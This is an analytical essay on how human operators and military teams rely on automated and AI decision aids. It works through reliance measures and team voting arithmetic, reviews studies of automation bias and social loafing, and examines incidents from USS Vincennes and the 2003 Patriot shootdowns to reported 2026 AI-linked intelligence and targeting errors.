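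In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures that also use the person's first answer. Relative AI reliance measures how often people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the aid was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the aid was wrong.

The example of routine and unusual contacts shows the difference. Suppose every contact is either a merchant ship or a warship, and that within each kind of traffic the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. On average, in 100 contacts, both will be right on 68, only the aid on 17, only the operator on 12, and neither on 3.

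| | Always follows the aid | Never follows it | Follows it on routine contacts only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% | 91.25% |
| Overreliance, older measure (share of wrong advice) | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| Underreliance, older measure (share of correct advice) | 0% | 20% | 3% |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0% | 100% | 75% |

On the older measure, the operator who never follows the aid overrelies on 20% of its wrong advice, because she independently made the same mistake as the aid in three of the 15 cases where it was wrong. She therefore appears to overrely less than the operator who uses the aid well. The newer measures correctly show that she doesn't rely on the aid at all, and only the selective operator scores well on both.

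Neither measure includes cases where the person and the aid agreed from the start, so neither would show whether an explanation made people surer of a shared mistake. Both also treat all errors alike, whereas the method that Wang and colleagues used can weight a friendly death more heavily than a missed enemy. Finally, both require knowing the correct answer and the person's answer before seeing the aid's. A ship's crew seldom records that first answer because the aid's label is usually there before anyone has looked.

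A trust questionnaire is far easier to run, but it cannot distinguish an operator who always follows the aid from one who follows it selectively. Both could accurately say that they trust it to be right 85% of the time, even though their results would differ by more than six points.

Operators' trust ratings don't reliably predict how much they use a system. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US military aviators handle four simulated tasks at once with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Aviators who were more inclined to trust technology in general reported more trust in this automation. Neither rating predicted how much they used it, but the type of task and the workload did. With 17 participants, the study could have missed a modest link between trust and use. In one experiment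 from the Canadian project, trust and reliance were correlated, but in another, changing the device's feedback and how it was activated affected trust while reliance generally stayed the same.

The Australian Army Research Centre draws the same lesson from its work on ethical decisions. Its researchers recorded what participants chose in realistic simulations, whereas earlier work had relied on surveys. Their findings suggest that people may sometimes ignore the data an aid shows them, contrary to what most researchers assume.

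When an operator accepts a correct label, the log entry is the same whether they checked the label or accepted it without reading it. To tell the difference, researchers have to include some wrong labels and see which operators accept them.

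## Teams whose members trust the same system differently

If one operator accepts a wrong label, the whole crew is not committed to it if a colleague notices the mistake. The argument for designing around individuals doesn't account for this. Its fourth step is that operators who require different levels of competence from the same aid will rely on it unevenly, and its fifth is that uneven reliance harms the team.

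Crews probably rely unevenly on their aids, but different thresholds may not be the reason. Operators also differ in skill, workload and experience with the aid, and their trust in an aid has often been a poor predictor of how much they use it. The fifth step is more doubtful, because some teams do better when one member follows the aid and the others ignore it.

### How much a team relies on an aid

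Team reliance is how much a group's joint decision depends on the aid, whether members consulted it themselves or took their answer from someone who had. One measure of it is how often the team's decision would change if the aid's advice changed from right to wrong and everything else stayed the same.

When team members judge a contact in parallel and then vote, the team's reliance on the aid can differ a lot from the members' average reliance. Suppose one of three operators always follows the aid and the others never do. The aid then affects the result only when the other two disagree. If a second operator starts to always follow the aid, their votes always form a majority, so the team's decision depends entirely on the aid.

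Members can also check one another. If one operator accepts or corrects the aid's label and a colleague reviews the result, a wrong label remains only when both miss it. Two operators who each miss 40% of wrong labels, independently of each other, together miss 16%. A sceptic who misses 10% and a trusting colleague who misses 70% have the same average, but together they miss only 7%. The sceptic would probably also query more correct labels, which takes time.

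All of this assumes people check as carefully as they would alone. If the reviewer checks only half the labels a colleague has approved, the share of wrong labels that the evenly matched pair misses rises from 16% to 28%.

### Three operators and a vote

Suppose three operators must decide whether each contact is hostile or harmless. Working alone, each operator is right 80% of the time. The aid is right 90% of the time, and all their errors are independent. An operator who defers to the aid always votes for its answer.

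| Operators who defer | Team is right | Decisions that would change with the aid's advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.6% | 0% |
| One | 92.8% | 32% |
| Two | 90% | 100% |
| Three | 90% | 100% |

If nobody defers to the aid, the team is right whenever at least two operators are, which happens in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%, of cases. If one operator defers, the team is right when the aid and at least one of the other two operators are right, or when the aid is wrong but both of the others are right. This happens in 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) + 0.1 × 0.8², or 92.8%, of cases.

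One operator who defers to the aid improves the team's vote because the aid is more accurate than that operator's own judgement and errs on different contacts from the other two operators. A second operator who defers adds no new information, because the team then counts the aid's answer twice and the third operator's judgement no longer affects the result.

In this example, a team with uneven reliance is right about three percentage points more often than one with uniform trust or uniform distrust, but uneven reliance is a crude way to combine the judgements. If all three operators decided before seeing the aid's answer, and the team followed the aid unless all three disagreed with it, the team would be right 94.4% of the time.

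The team's accuracy also depends on which members defer to the aid. In the earlier example, the three operators are right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time alone, and the aid is right 85% of the time. If errors are again assumed to be independent and no one defers, a majority vote is right 89.8% of the time. This rises to about 95.6% if only the weakest operator defers, but falls to 85.4% if only the strongest does.

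Good calibration in each member does not guarantee a good joint decision, at least when every vote counts equally. Under the comparison rule, the two weaker operators should both follow the aid if they assess themselves accurately, because it is more accurate than either of them. They then always outvote the strongest operator, and the team is right 85% of the time, nearly five points less than with no aid. If the weakest operator overrates themselves and refuses the aid, the team's accuracy rises to about 91.9%, although the same overconfidence lowered the operators' average accuracy by more than eight points when they worked separately.

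### When everyone makes the same mistakes

The assumption that errors are independent is optimistic, because a poor radar return or an enemy ship behaving like a merchant could mislead both the operators and the aid. The table shows how such shared errors affect the vote. The operators are still each right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, but the operators do worse on the contacts that the aid gets wrong. The table assumes that the operators' errors are otherwise unrelated to one another.

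| Operators who defer | Operators right on 80% of the aid's errors | Right on 50% | Right on 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.6% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| One | 92.8% | 90.0% | 88.8% |
| Two or three | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

A mixed team, in which one operator defers to the aid and two ignore it, is more accurate than a team in which all three defer only if the two are each right on more than half of the contacts that the aid gets wrong. If each is right on a share *b* of those contacts, each must be wrong on (1 + *b*)/9 of the contacts that the aid gets right, to keep an overall accuracy of 80%. Together they correct the aid's error in 0.1 × *b*² of cases and overrule a correct answer in 0.9 × ((1 + *b*)/9)² of cases. The first figure is larger only when *b* is above one half. That is plausible for operators with a visual sighting or a voice report that the aid lacks, and less so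 for those looking at the same radar track.

Team accuracy also suffers when the operators make the same mistakes. If all three would err on the same contacts without the aid, the two who ignore it always outvote the one who follows it, and the team is right only 80% of the time.

An aid can create shared mistakes by showing everyone the same wrong answer. Baker and colleagues estimated the effect on teams in their drone experiment by simulating teams from the answers of 17 people who had worked alone, weighting each answer by how quickly the person had responded. When the AI's advice was wrong, simulated teams of eight were right 74.1% of the time if the advice was instant and 100% of the time if it was delayed.

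Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to instant advice making people's errors more alike, but their figures do not require that explanation. Individuals given instant advice were right only about half the time, and people that accurate gain almost nothing from a majority vote even if their errors are independent. Individuals given delayed advice were right 61.1% of the time, so a majority vote among eight of them with independent errors would be right about 73% of the time, well short of 100%. Something other than simple voting must have raised both results, presumably the weighting by response time. Real teammates could also have talked to each other.

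### Two-person aircrews

In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied whether a second crew member protects against overreliance. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 48 students flew a simple simulator alone and 96 flew it in pairs. Skitka et al. (2000) published the comparison of crews with individuals in *Automation bias and errors*.

The pilot used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button on passing each waypoint on a map. An aid announced these events and recommended what to do. Over four flights, it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directions. The students knew that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. In the pairs, both students were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems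 to solve, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

If two people each missed about 31% of unannounced events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. An experiment of this size should have detected such a large improvement. Either the co-pilots were hardly watching the gauges, or pilots and co-pilots tended to miss the same events.

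Students who learned about errors of omission and commission in training followed 2.59 wrong directions on average, compared with 3.84 for students who received ordinary training. Learning about these errors did not reduce omissions. Neither telling students that they must verify every direction nor displaying the word "Verify" on the screen significantly affected either type of error.

The pairs were students with little practice working together, while airline crews have procedures for checking one another. Skitka mentions a companion study with pilots at NASA Ames, in which the bias persisted in two-person crews. But every pilot in that study flew in a crew, so it cannot show how much a second pilot helps.

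The students' attitude to the aid may explain part of the problem. In a related experiment where everyone worked alone, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both types. In a crew of two with an aid, each person may therefore leave the checking to the aid as well as to the other person.

### Less effort when someone else is checking

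Engineers often add a backup component to make a system more reliable. If one component fails one time in ten, two independent ones will both fail only one time in a hundred. People who share a task are not independent, because each knows about the other. Psychologists call the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone "social loafing".

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Their 36 participants, almost all students, ran a simulated control room for a chemical plant. They supervised an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers and proposed what to do. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to open two readings. Some participants were solely responsible for supervising the system, while others shared that responsibility with a partner at the next workstation. A partition separated the partners,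 who were not allowed to talk. Every participant also had two other tasks to do alone.

Over 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes, people working alone made 112.3 full checks on average and people with a partner made 84.6. The difference grew over time as solo participants checked slightly more and those with partners slightly less. When a diagnosis counted as checked if either partner had checked it, pairs checked 125, not significantly more than one person working alone.

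The averages in Cymek and colleagues' experiment suggest that loafing cancelled part of the benefit of a second person, although they conclude that it can cancel all of it. Two people who checked independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137 diagnoses, so the pairs achieved roughly half of the possible gain. With so few pairs, the experiment could not reliably distinguish a gain of that size from none. It also measured only checking, not error detection, because the automatic system never made a mistake.

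*Redundant Automation Monitoring*, a 2018 follow-up with two experiments, did include errors. People who shared the monitoring and expected only their team's performance to count found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

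A 25% drop would not normally cancel the benefit of a second person. If someone working alone finds 80% of failures, two partners who each find 60% independently would find 84% together. The advantage probably disappeared because partners overlooked many of the same failures, or because people working alone missed very few. Partners could easily overlook the same failures if both relaxed at the same times, for instance when their other tasks became demanding.

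These experiments concern trust in a partner as much as trust in the aid. In a mixed crew, an operator who trusts the aid has an especially good reason to stop checking it if they know that a sceptical colleague examines everything. That would be efficient as long as the sceptic kept checking, but only one person would then be checking while the commander thought both were.

### Groups that discuss an AI's advice

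Letting people discuss a decision does not necessarily make them rely less on the aid. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, recruited 326 people online to predict, alone or in groups, whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that some American states have used for this purpose. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

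The groups followed the program more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more accurate. But when groups overturned a wrong prediction, they were more confident in their decision than individuals were.

Discussion may have increased people's trust in the program, but the groups might have followed it more even if no one's opinion of it had changed. Suppose each person alone follows the program in 80% of cases, and three such people vote. If their choices are independent, the majority will follow the program in 89.6% of cases. The calculation is the same as in the voting example, with "agrees with the program" in place of "is right". Pooling people's choices amplifies whatever most of them already tend to do. It would raise reliance on wrong predictions as well as right ones, as long as individuals followed both more than half the time.

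The chat logs also show the program influencing groups more directly. Some groups used its prediction as a starting point, and some used it to settle disagreements. Using the aid as a tiebreaker gives it the most influence on the contacts where people are least sure, which is useful if the aid is better than they are on those contacts and dangerous if it isn't. When the aid breaks ties, a sceptic who splits the vote may also hand it the decision.

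Chiang and colleagues also compared groups whose members had similar thinking styles with more varied groups. The varied groups relied on the program significantly less but were no more accurate. This result is only indirectly relevant to step 5, since people with different thinking styles may trust an aid equally. A direct test would first measure how readily each person follows the aid, then form uniform and mixed groups with the same average readiness. If step 5 is right, the mixed groups should do worse.

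### How trust spreads between teammates

Differences in how much crew members trust an aid may not last, because the members tell one another what they think of it. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, propose a mathematical model of this process, which they call trust inference and propagation. It extends Guo and Yang's model for individuals, in which trust is α / (α + β), where α stands for good experience of a machine and β for bad.

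Consider two operators, Ann and Ben, who each work with one of two drones. After a session with her drone, Ann updates her trust from direct experience:

α becomes α + *w* × (share of the drone's answers that were right)

β becomes β + *v* × (share that were wrong).

As in the earlier model, *w* and *v* are her personal weights for successes and failures. Ben then reports how much he trusts the other drone, which Ann did not use in that session. Let *A* be Ann's existing trust in that drone, *B* the trust Ben reports, and *R* Ann's trust in Ben, all from 0 to 1. She updates her trust in the drone from this indirect experience:

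if *B* is higher than *A*, α becomes α + *w*′ × *R* × (*B* − *A*)

if *B* is lower than *A*, β becomes β + *v*′ × *R* × (*A* − *B*).

Ann changes her opinion more when Ben's differs more from hers and when she trusts him more. If they already agree, her opinion stays the same.

Suppose that Ann has α = 6 and β = 4, so her trust is 0.6. Ben reports 0.9, Ann's trust in Ben is 0.8, and *w*′ is 5. She adds 5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.2 to α, and her trust rises to 7.2/11.2, or about 0.64. If she trusted Ben half as much, her trust would rise to about 0.62. If she had started with ten times as much experience of the drone (α = 60 and β = 40), the original report would raise her trust only to about 0.605. According to the model, colleagues' opinions of an aid therefore change a new crew member's trust much more than a veteran's.

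The model has six settings for each person and drone: the starting values of α and β and the four weights. Guo and colleagues chose the settings that made a person's reported trust ratings most probable. They treated each rating as a draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on α and β, and maximised

Σ log Beta(*T*ₖ | αₖ, βₖ),

where *T*ₖ is the person's rating after session *k*.

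They tested the model on 15 pairs of people, who searched for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, a random draw decided who got which drone, and each person examined ten locations with a three-second limit. Participants then rated the drone they had just used and sent the rating to their partner. After seeing their partner's rating, they rated the other drone and the partner. A bonus based on the pair's joint performance gave them a reason to report honestly.

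The model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A version without indirect experience had errors of 0.085 and 0.107.

This is weaker support than it looks. The simpler version is the full model with *w*′ and *v*′ set to zero, so the full model has two extra parameters to fit to the same ratings. The simpler version also holds a person's trust in a drone constant during the sessions when their partner had the drone, which is about half of all sessions. Almost any rule that let trust change in those sessions would have fitted better. Predicting people's later ratings from their earlier ones would be a harder test.

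The procedure also made it easy for trust to spread. Participants saw a partner's rating and immediately had to rate the same drone, with no other new information about its performance. On a ship, by contrast, operators often watch the same aid at the same time and rarely express their trust as a number. Still, the experiment shows that people's ratings can follow a partner's when they have little other information.

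Repeated conversation is another difficulty for the model. Ann and Ben could keep exchanging ratings of a drone that neither had used since their last exchange. Their ratings would move closer together and each would gain "experience" of the drone, so both would become harder to persuade later, even though neither had any new evidence.

Agreeing on how much to trust the aid could make a team less accurate. In the original voting example, the team does best when exactly one operator defers to the aid. Accuracy falls from 92.8% to 90% if that operator persuades the others to defer too, and to 89.6% if the others persuade that operator not to.

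Operators' thresholds might still differ after this process, however. Sharing what they have seen should make their estimates of the aid's competence, *c*, more similar, but it need not change the competence they require, *t*. Two operators could come to agree that an aid is right about 85% of the time and still disagree about whether that is good enough. The model uses overall trust ratings, so it cannot separate agreement about *c* from agreement about *t*.

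### Going along with the majority

Reliance can spread through a team without trust, because an operator who doubts a label may accept it when everyone else has. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer, and many went along with it even though they could see it was wrong. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, where people take others' agreement as evidence, from normative conformity, where they go along to avoid standing out.

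In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people respond to advice from several AIs. Participants worked alone, so the results concern conformity to a panel of machines and apply to crews only by analogy. In the main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions on one of three topics: a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. For each prediction, participants gave an initial answer, received advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Every AI was right in 35 of the 50 cases.

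Three AIs were better than one in two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy from 64% to 68% for dating. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors.

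Unanimity had a much larger effect than the number of advisers. The table shows what people did when they had three AI advisers and their first answer differed from the majority's.

| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the AIs' right answer: income | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% |
| Kept own right answer when the AIs were wrong: income | 21% | 60% |
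| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a right answer, but also less likely to give up a wrong one. Giving way to a unanimous panel is partly sensible, since AIs that all agree are more likely to be right. Few participants reported feeling pressured (average ratings were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6), which suggests that most treated the AIs' agreement as evidence.

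Agreement within a crew may be weaker evidence than it looks, because three colleagues who have each accepted the aid's label may be repeating a single judgement. If so, the fourth operator has no more reason to defer to them than to the aid. If one colleague says they checked the radar track and disagree, theirs may be the only independent opinion in the room. The effect of the dissenting AI gives some reason to think that such a colleague, even when outvoted, would help others to speak up.

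In 2026, Gor and colleagues studied a quiz tournament in which real human teams had more than one AI adviser. The teams often kept a wrong first answer when one adviser agreed with it, so agreeing with one adviser can lead a team to rely too little on another.

Teams with several sources of advice also have to work out which one failed. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this in a naval game with 26 people, each of whom played alone as the commander. Players had five aircraft to divide between defending their carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI recommended how many to use for defence, and another how many for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and learned how well they had done overall only at the end of the game.

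Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but often changed the wrong thing. They struggled to tell which adviser's recommendations had caused the bad result, and tended to blame one adviser. Even a careful player could have found this hard, since an early decision affected every later one.

When a wrong label appears on the shared display, an operator may not know whether the aid produced it, a colleague accepted it without looking, or a colleague overruled a correct label. An operator who guesses wrong may lose trust in a sound aid, or in the one colleague who was checking it, and pass that distrust on to the rest of the crew.

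## Reliance passed along a chain of command

People further up the chain of command are even less able to trace a wrong label to its source, because most of them never see the aid. Suppose an operator accepts the aid's label "hostile" and reports over a voice circuit that the contact is hostile, without mentioning the aid. The watch officer takes this as a trained colleague's finding and repeats it to the captain, who may pass it to a headquarters ashore. Each listener judges only whether to believe the person reporting, so nobody after the operator asks whether the aid is good enough.

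Whether people know that a label came from an aid affects whose threshold matters. Suppose the four operators who require an aid to label 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of contacts correctly all judge that it gets about 85% right. If all four had to approve each label and knew its source, the two stricter operators would reject it. But if the operator at the console reports the label as their own finding, only that operator's threshold matters, and the label gets through whenever that operator is one of the two more lenient ones.

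### Three approvals of one output

If one in ten unidentified aircraft is hostile, and an aid correctly labels 90% of hostile aircraft and 90% of harmless ones, its "hostile" label is right only half the time. Out of 100 aircraft, it will label nine hostile ones and nine harmless ones as hostile.

If two more sources that are equally accurate, and whose errors are independent, also label the aircraft hostile, each multiplies the odds that it is hostile by nine (90% divided by 10%). The odds rise from even to 9 to 1 with the first source and 81 to 1 with the second, a probability of almost 99%. If two officers only repeat the aid's label, the probability is still 50%. A captain who hears three people call the aircraft hostile cannot tell these cases apart without asking how each of them knows.

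An officer's approval adds information only if the officer is more likely to refuse a wrong label than a right one. Its strength is

share of right labels approved / share of wrong labels approved.

An officer who approves every label scores 1, and the approval doesn't change the probability that a label is right. An officer who approves 95% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones scores about 1.19. If two such officers judge independently and both approve a label, the probability that it is right rises from 50% to about 59%. The actual increase may be smaller, since people in laboratory experiments often checked less when they shared the job with someone else.

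### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and flew towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after takeoff.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement that Aegis could not identify aircraft types and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to. An operator first labeled the aircraft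 "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing order that covered every flight out of Iran.

Aegis correctly showed an aircraft climbing steadily and answering the ship's identification signals only in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. This was consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the system's information. The crew therefore disregarded accurate data, although Aegis had not correctly labelled the aircraft.

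The wrong label came from a separate panel for reading aircraft identification codes. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The panel did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it was still picking up signals from around the airfield. It showed a code in Mode II, a military mode, and the crew associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, with that day's atmospheric conditions carrying its signal unusually far.

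The supervisor announced a possible F-14 on an internal voice circuit, and another operator added "F-14" to the track on the large screens. A third, the tactical information coordinator, interrogated the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but became convinced it was an F-14. Some of the crew believed the ship's signals intelligence station had also reported one. Fogarty thought it probably had, but the station's operator denied it. If the operator was right, these crew members counted one mistaken report as two. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, and nobody else challenged the label.

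In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or given ranges that others heard as altitudes. Navy medical experts thought that stress might have led him to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected.

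Three others on watch supported the coordinator's account of a descent, though Crowe doubted that they had reached it independently. If each of the four people had a one in ten chance of making this mistake, and none influenced the others, all four would make it once in 10,000 times. Their agreement is therefore better evidence of a shared cause than of a descent. Some of the agreement may have arisen afterwards. One controller remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through while falling, about half a minute after the missiles hit.

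The officer advising Rogers on air defence repeated the report of a descent without checking his console. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens could not show altitude as it changed. Rogers had great confidence in this officer and relied on his spoken reports.

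The error also spread beyond the ship. The task force commander in Bahrain approved the engagement, provided that the *Vincennes* first warned the aircraft, but he had no time to verify the ship's information. He later said that one of his reasons was the ship's identification of the aircraft as an F-14. His headquarters reported the destruction of an Iranian F-14. In his first public account, Crowe said the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The ship's recordings showed that the aircraft had been climbing inside the corridor.

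The frigate USS *Sides*, 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, was also tracking the aircraft on its own radar. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because an F-14 had limited ability to attack ships. Two crew members thought it was a commercial flight. One recalled telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Fogarty's timeline lists no message giving either view to the *Vincennes*.

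The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft much like an F-14, and that the supposed descent was unlikely to have been decisive. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Rogers's testimony gives Crist's view some support, because Rogers said his confidence in his air-defence adviser had confirmed to him that the aircraft was a threat.

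### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. In both cases the system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

According to the British investigation into the loss of the Tornado, the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radar missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft did not answer their identification signals. They had about a minute to decide. Their battery was operating alone without its full communications equipment, which limited their view of other traffic in the area. Unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, they received a wrong classification from the system itself, and few people were in a position to contradict it. Nobody discovered the mistake in time to stop their missile.

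Army researchers examined these incidents in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss in Texas. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, report that Vane was worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". This was how the general described the problem when he asked for help. Nobody had measured the operators' trust, so his description doesn't establish that the system had easily passed the crew's threshold.

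The researchers mainly recommended that the Army give operators meaningful oversight of the system and reconsider how much expertise they need to run it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues describe the existing training as focused on crew drills. A crew that has practised firing whenever a track meets certain criteria may fire without judging how reliable the classification is.

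Operators who doubt the system also need a way to act on their doubts. Hawley and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which designers automate a task because machines seem better at it than people, then rely on people to notice when the machine is wrong. A Patriot operator with a minute to spare, no reply from the aircraft and no other view of the airspace has little to check the classification against. Holding fire might save a friendly aircraft, but if the target really is a missile, it could kill the crew.

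### The Chinese ship, 2026

In September 2026 CNN reported that false intelligence had nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. According to the intelligence, which circulated that spring during the war with Iran, a ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the military made plans in response.

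CNN based its account on four people familiar with the episode. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. The other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, so the account had no official confirmation when CNN published it.

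In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) explains that the error began with an analyst at Special Operations Command who asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst also had AI write this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the report circulated through the military.

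A single program had interpreted both the public and the classified sources, so any agreement between them depended on its reading of the cargo and was weaker evidence than such agreement would normally be. The report's familiar format also made it look like ordinary intelligence work. The officials who received it probably relied on their experience of such reports and on the organisation that issued this one. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), they found out about the AI only when they examined the report more closely, shortly before the planned operation.

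It is less clear what led them to look again. The Jerusalem Post reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command discovered that AI had produced the report, but the other accounts mention such an analyst only as the person who produced the report. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) says the episode appears to be "a textbook example" of automation bias. The analyst followed a wrong output, which makes this overreliance, but no public evidence shows what the analyst thought of the chatbot. Haste or the lack of any requirement to check the output could also explain the analyst's reliance on it. CNN reported that the military had no single standard for verifying information from AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force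 intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what the assessment is based on.

### Maven and the speed of targeting

In the same war, the US military used AI to help choose what to strike. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses machine learning to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier efficiency trial in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with only twenty people, performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, Central Command reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days.

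The software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Military Times. Two sources told CBS News that the military also used Anthropic's language model Claude in the attack, but the Pentagon had not said exactly how (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*).

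According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans approved strikes. But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

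Cooper and the critics could both be right, since a person can approve a target without verifying it. The researchers who studied Patriot crews use the term "positive human control" only when a firing decision rests on conscious problem-solving rather than on going along with the system. By that standard, an approval is weak evidence of human control unless it is clear what the person examined.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but several people can check different targets at once. With twenty people on duty around the clock, each target could get about 29 minutes of one person's time. That might be enough to compare a building with recent photographs, though probably not to investigate everyone who uses it. Staff could also have checked many of the targets before the war. The speed of the strikes therefore does not prove that verification was impossible. But at that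 scale, even a 1% error rate would mean ten wrong targets in a day.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* recounts that he also said the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. If the shortage persisted, faster software would have increased the number of targets to check without providing more people who knew how to check them.

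Kahn and colleagues think early accounts that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge targets from Lavender were probably incorrect. They attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an operator who approved doubtful targets may have been following the commanders' threshold rather than their own.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and some estimates are as high as 180.

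The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. According to Military Times, sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school. If so, someone in the organisation had the right information, but it did not reach the people who needed it or they did not act on it.

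It is not established that AI selected the school or recommended striking it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who hold humans responsible. Officials have not said whether a person verified the target. An outdated database entry could have caused the same strike without any AI. Software could also have made the problem worse by adding the entry to a target list where it looked as current as the rest.

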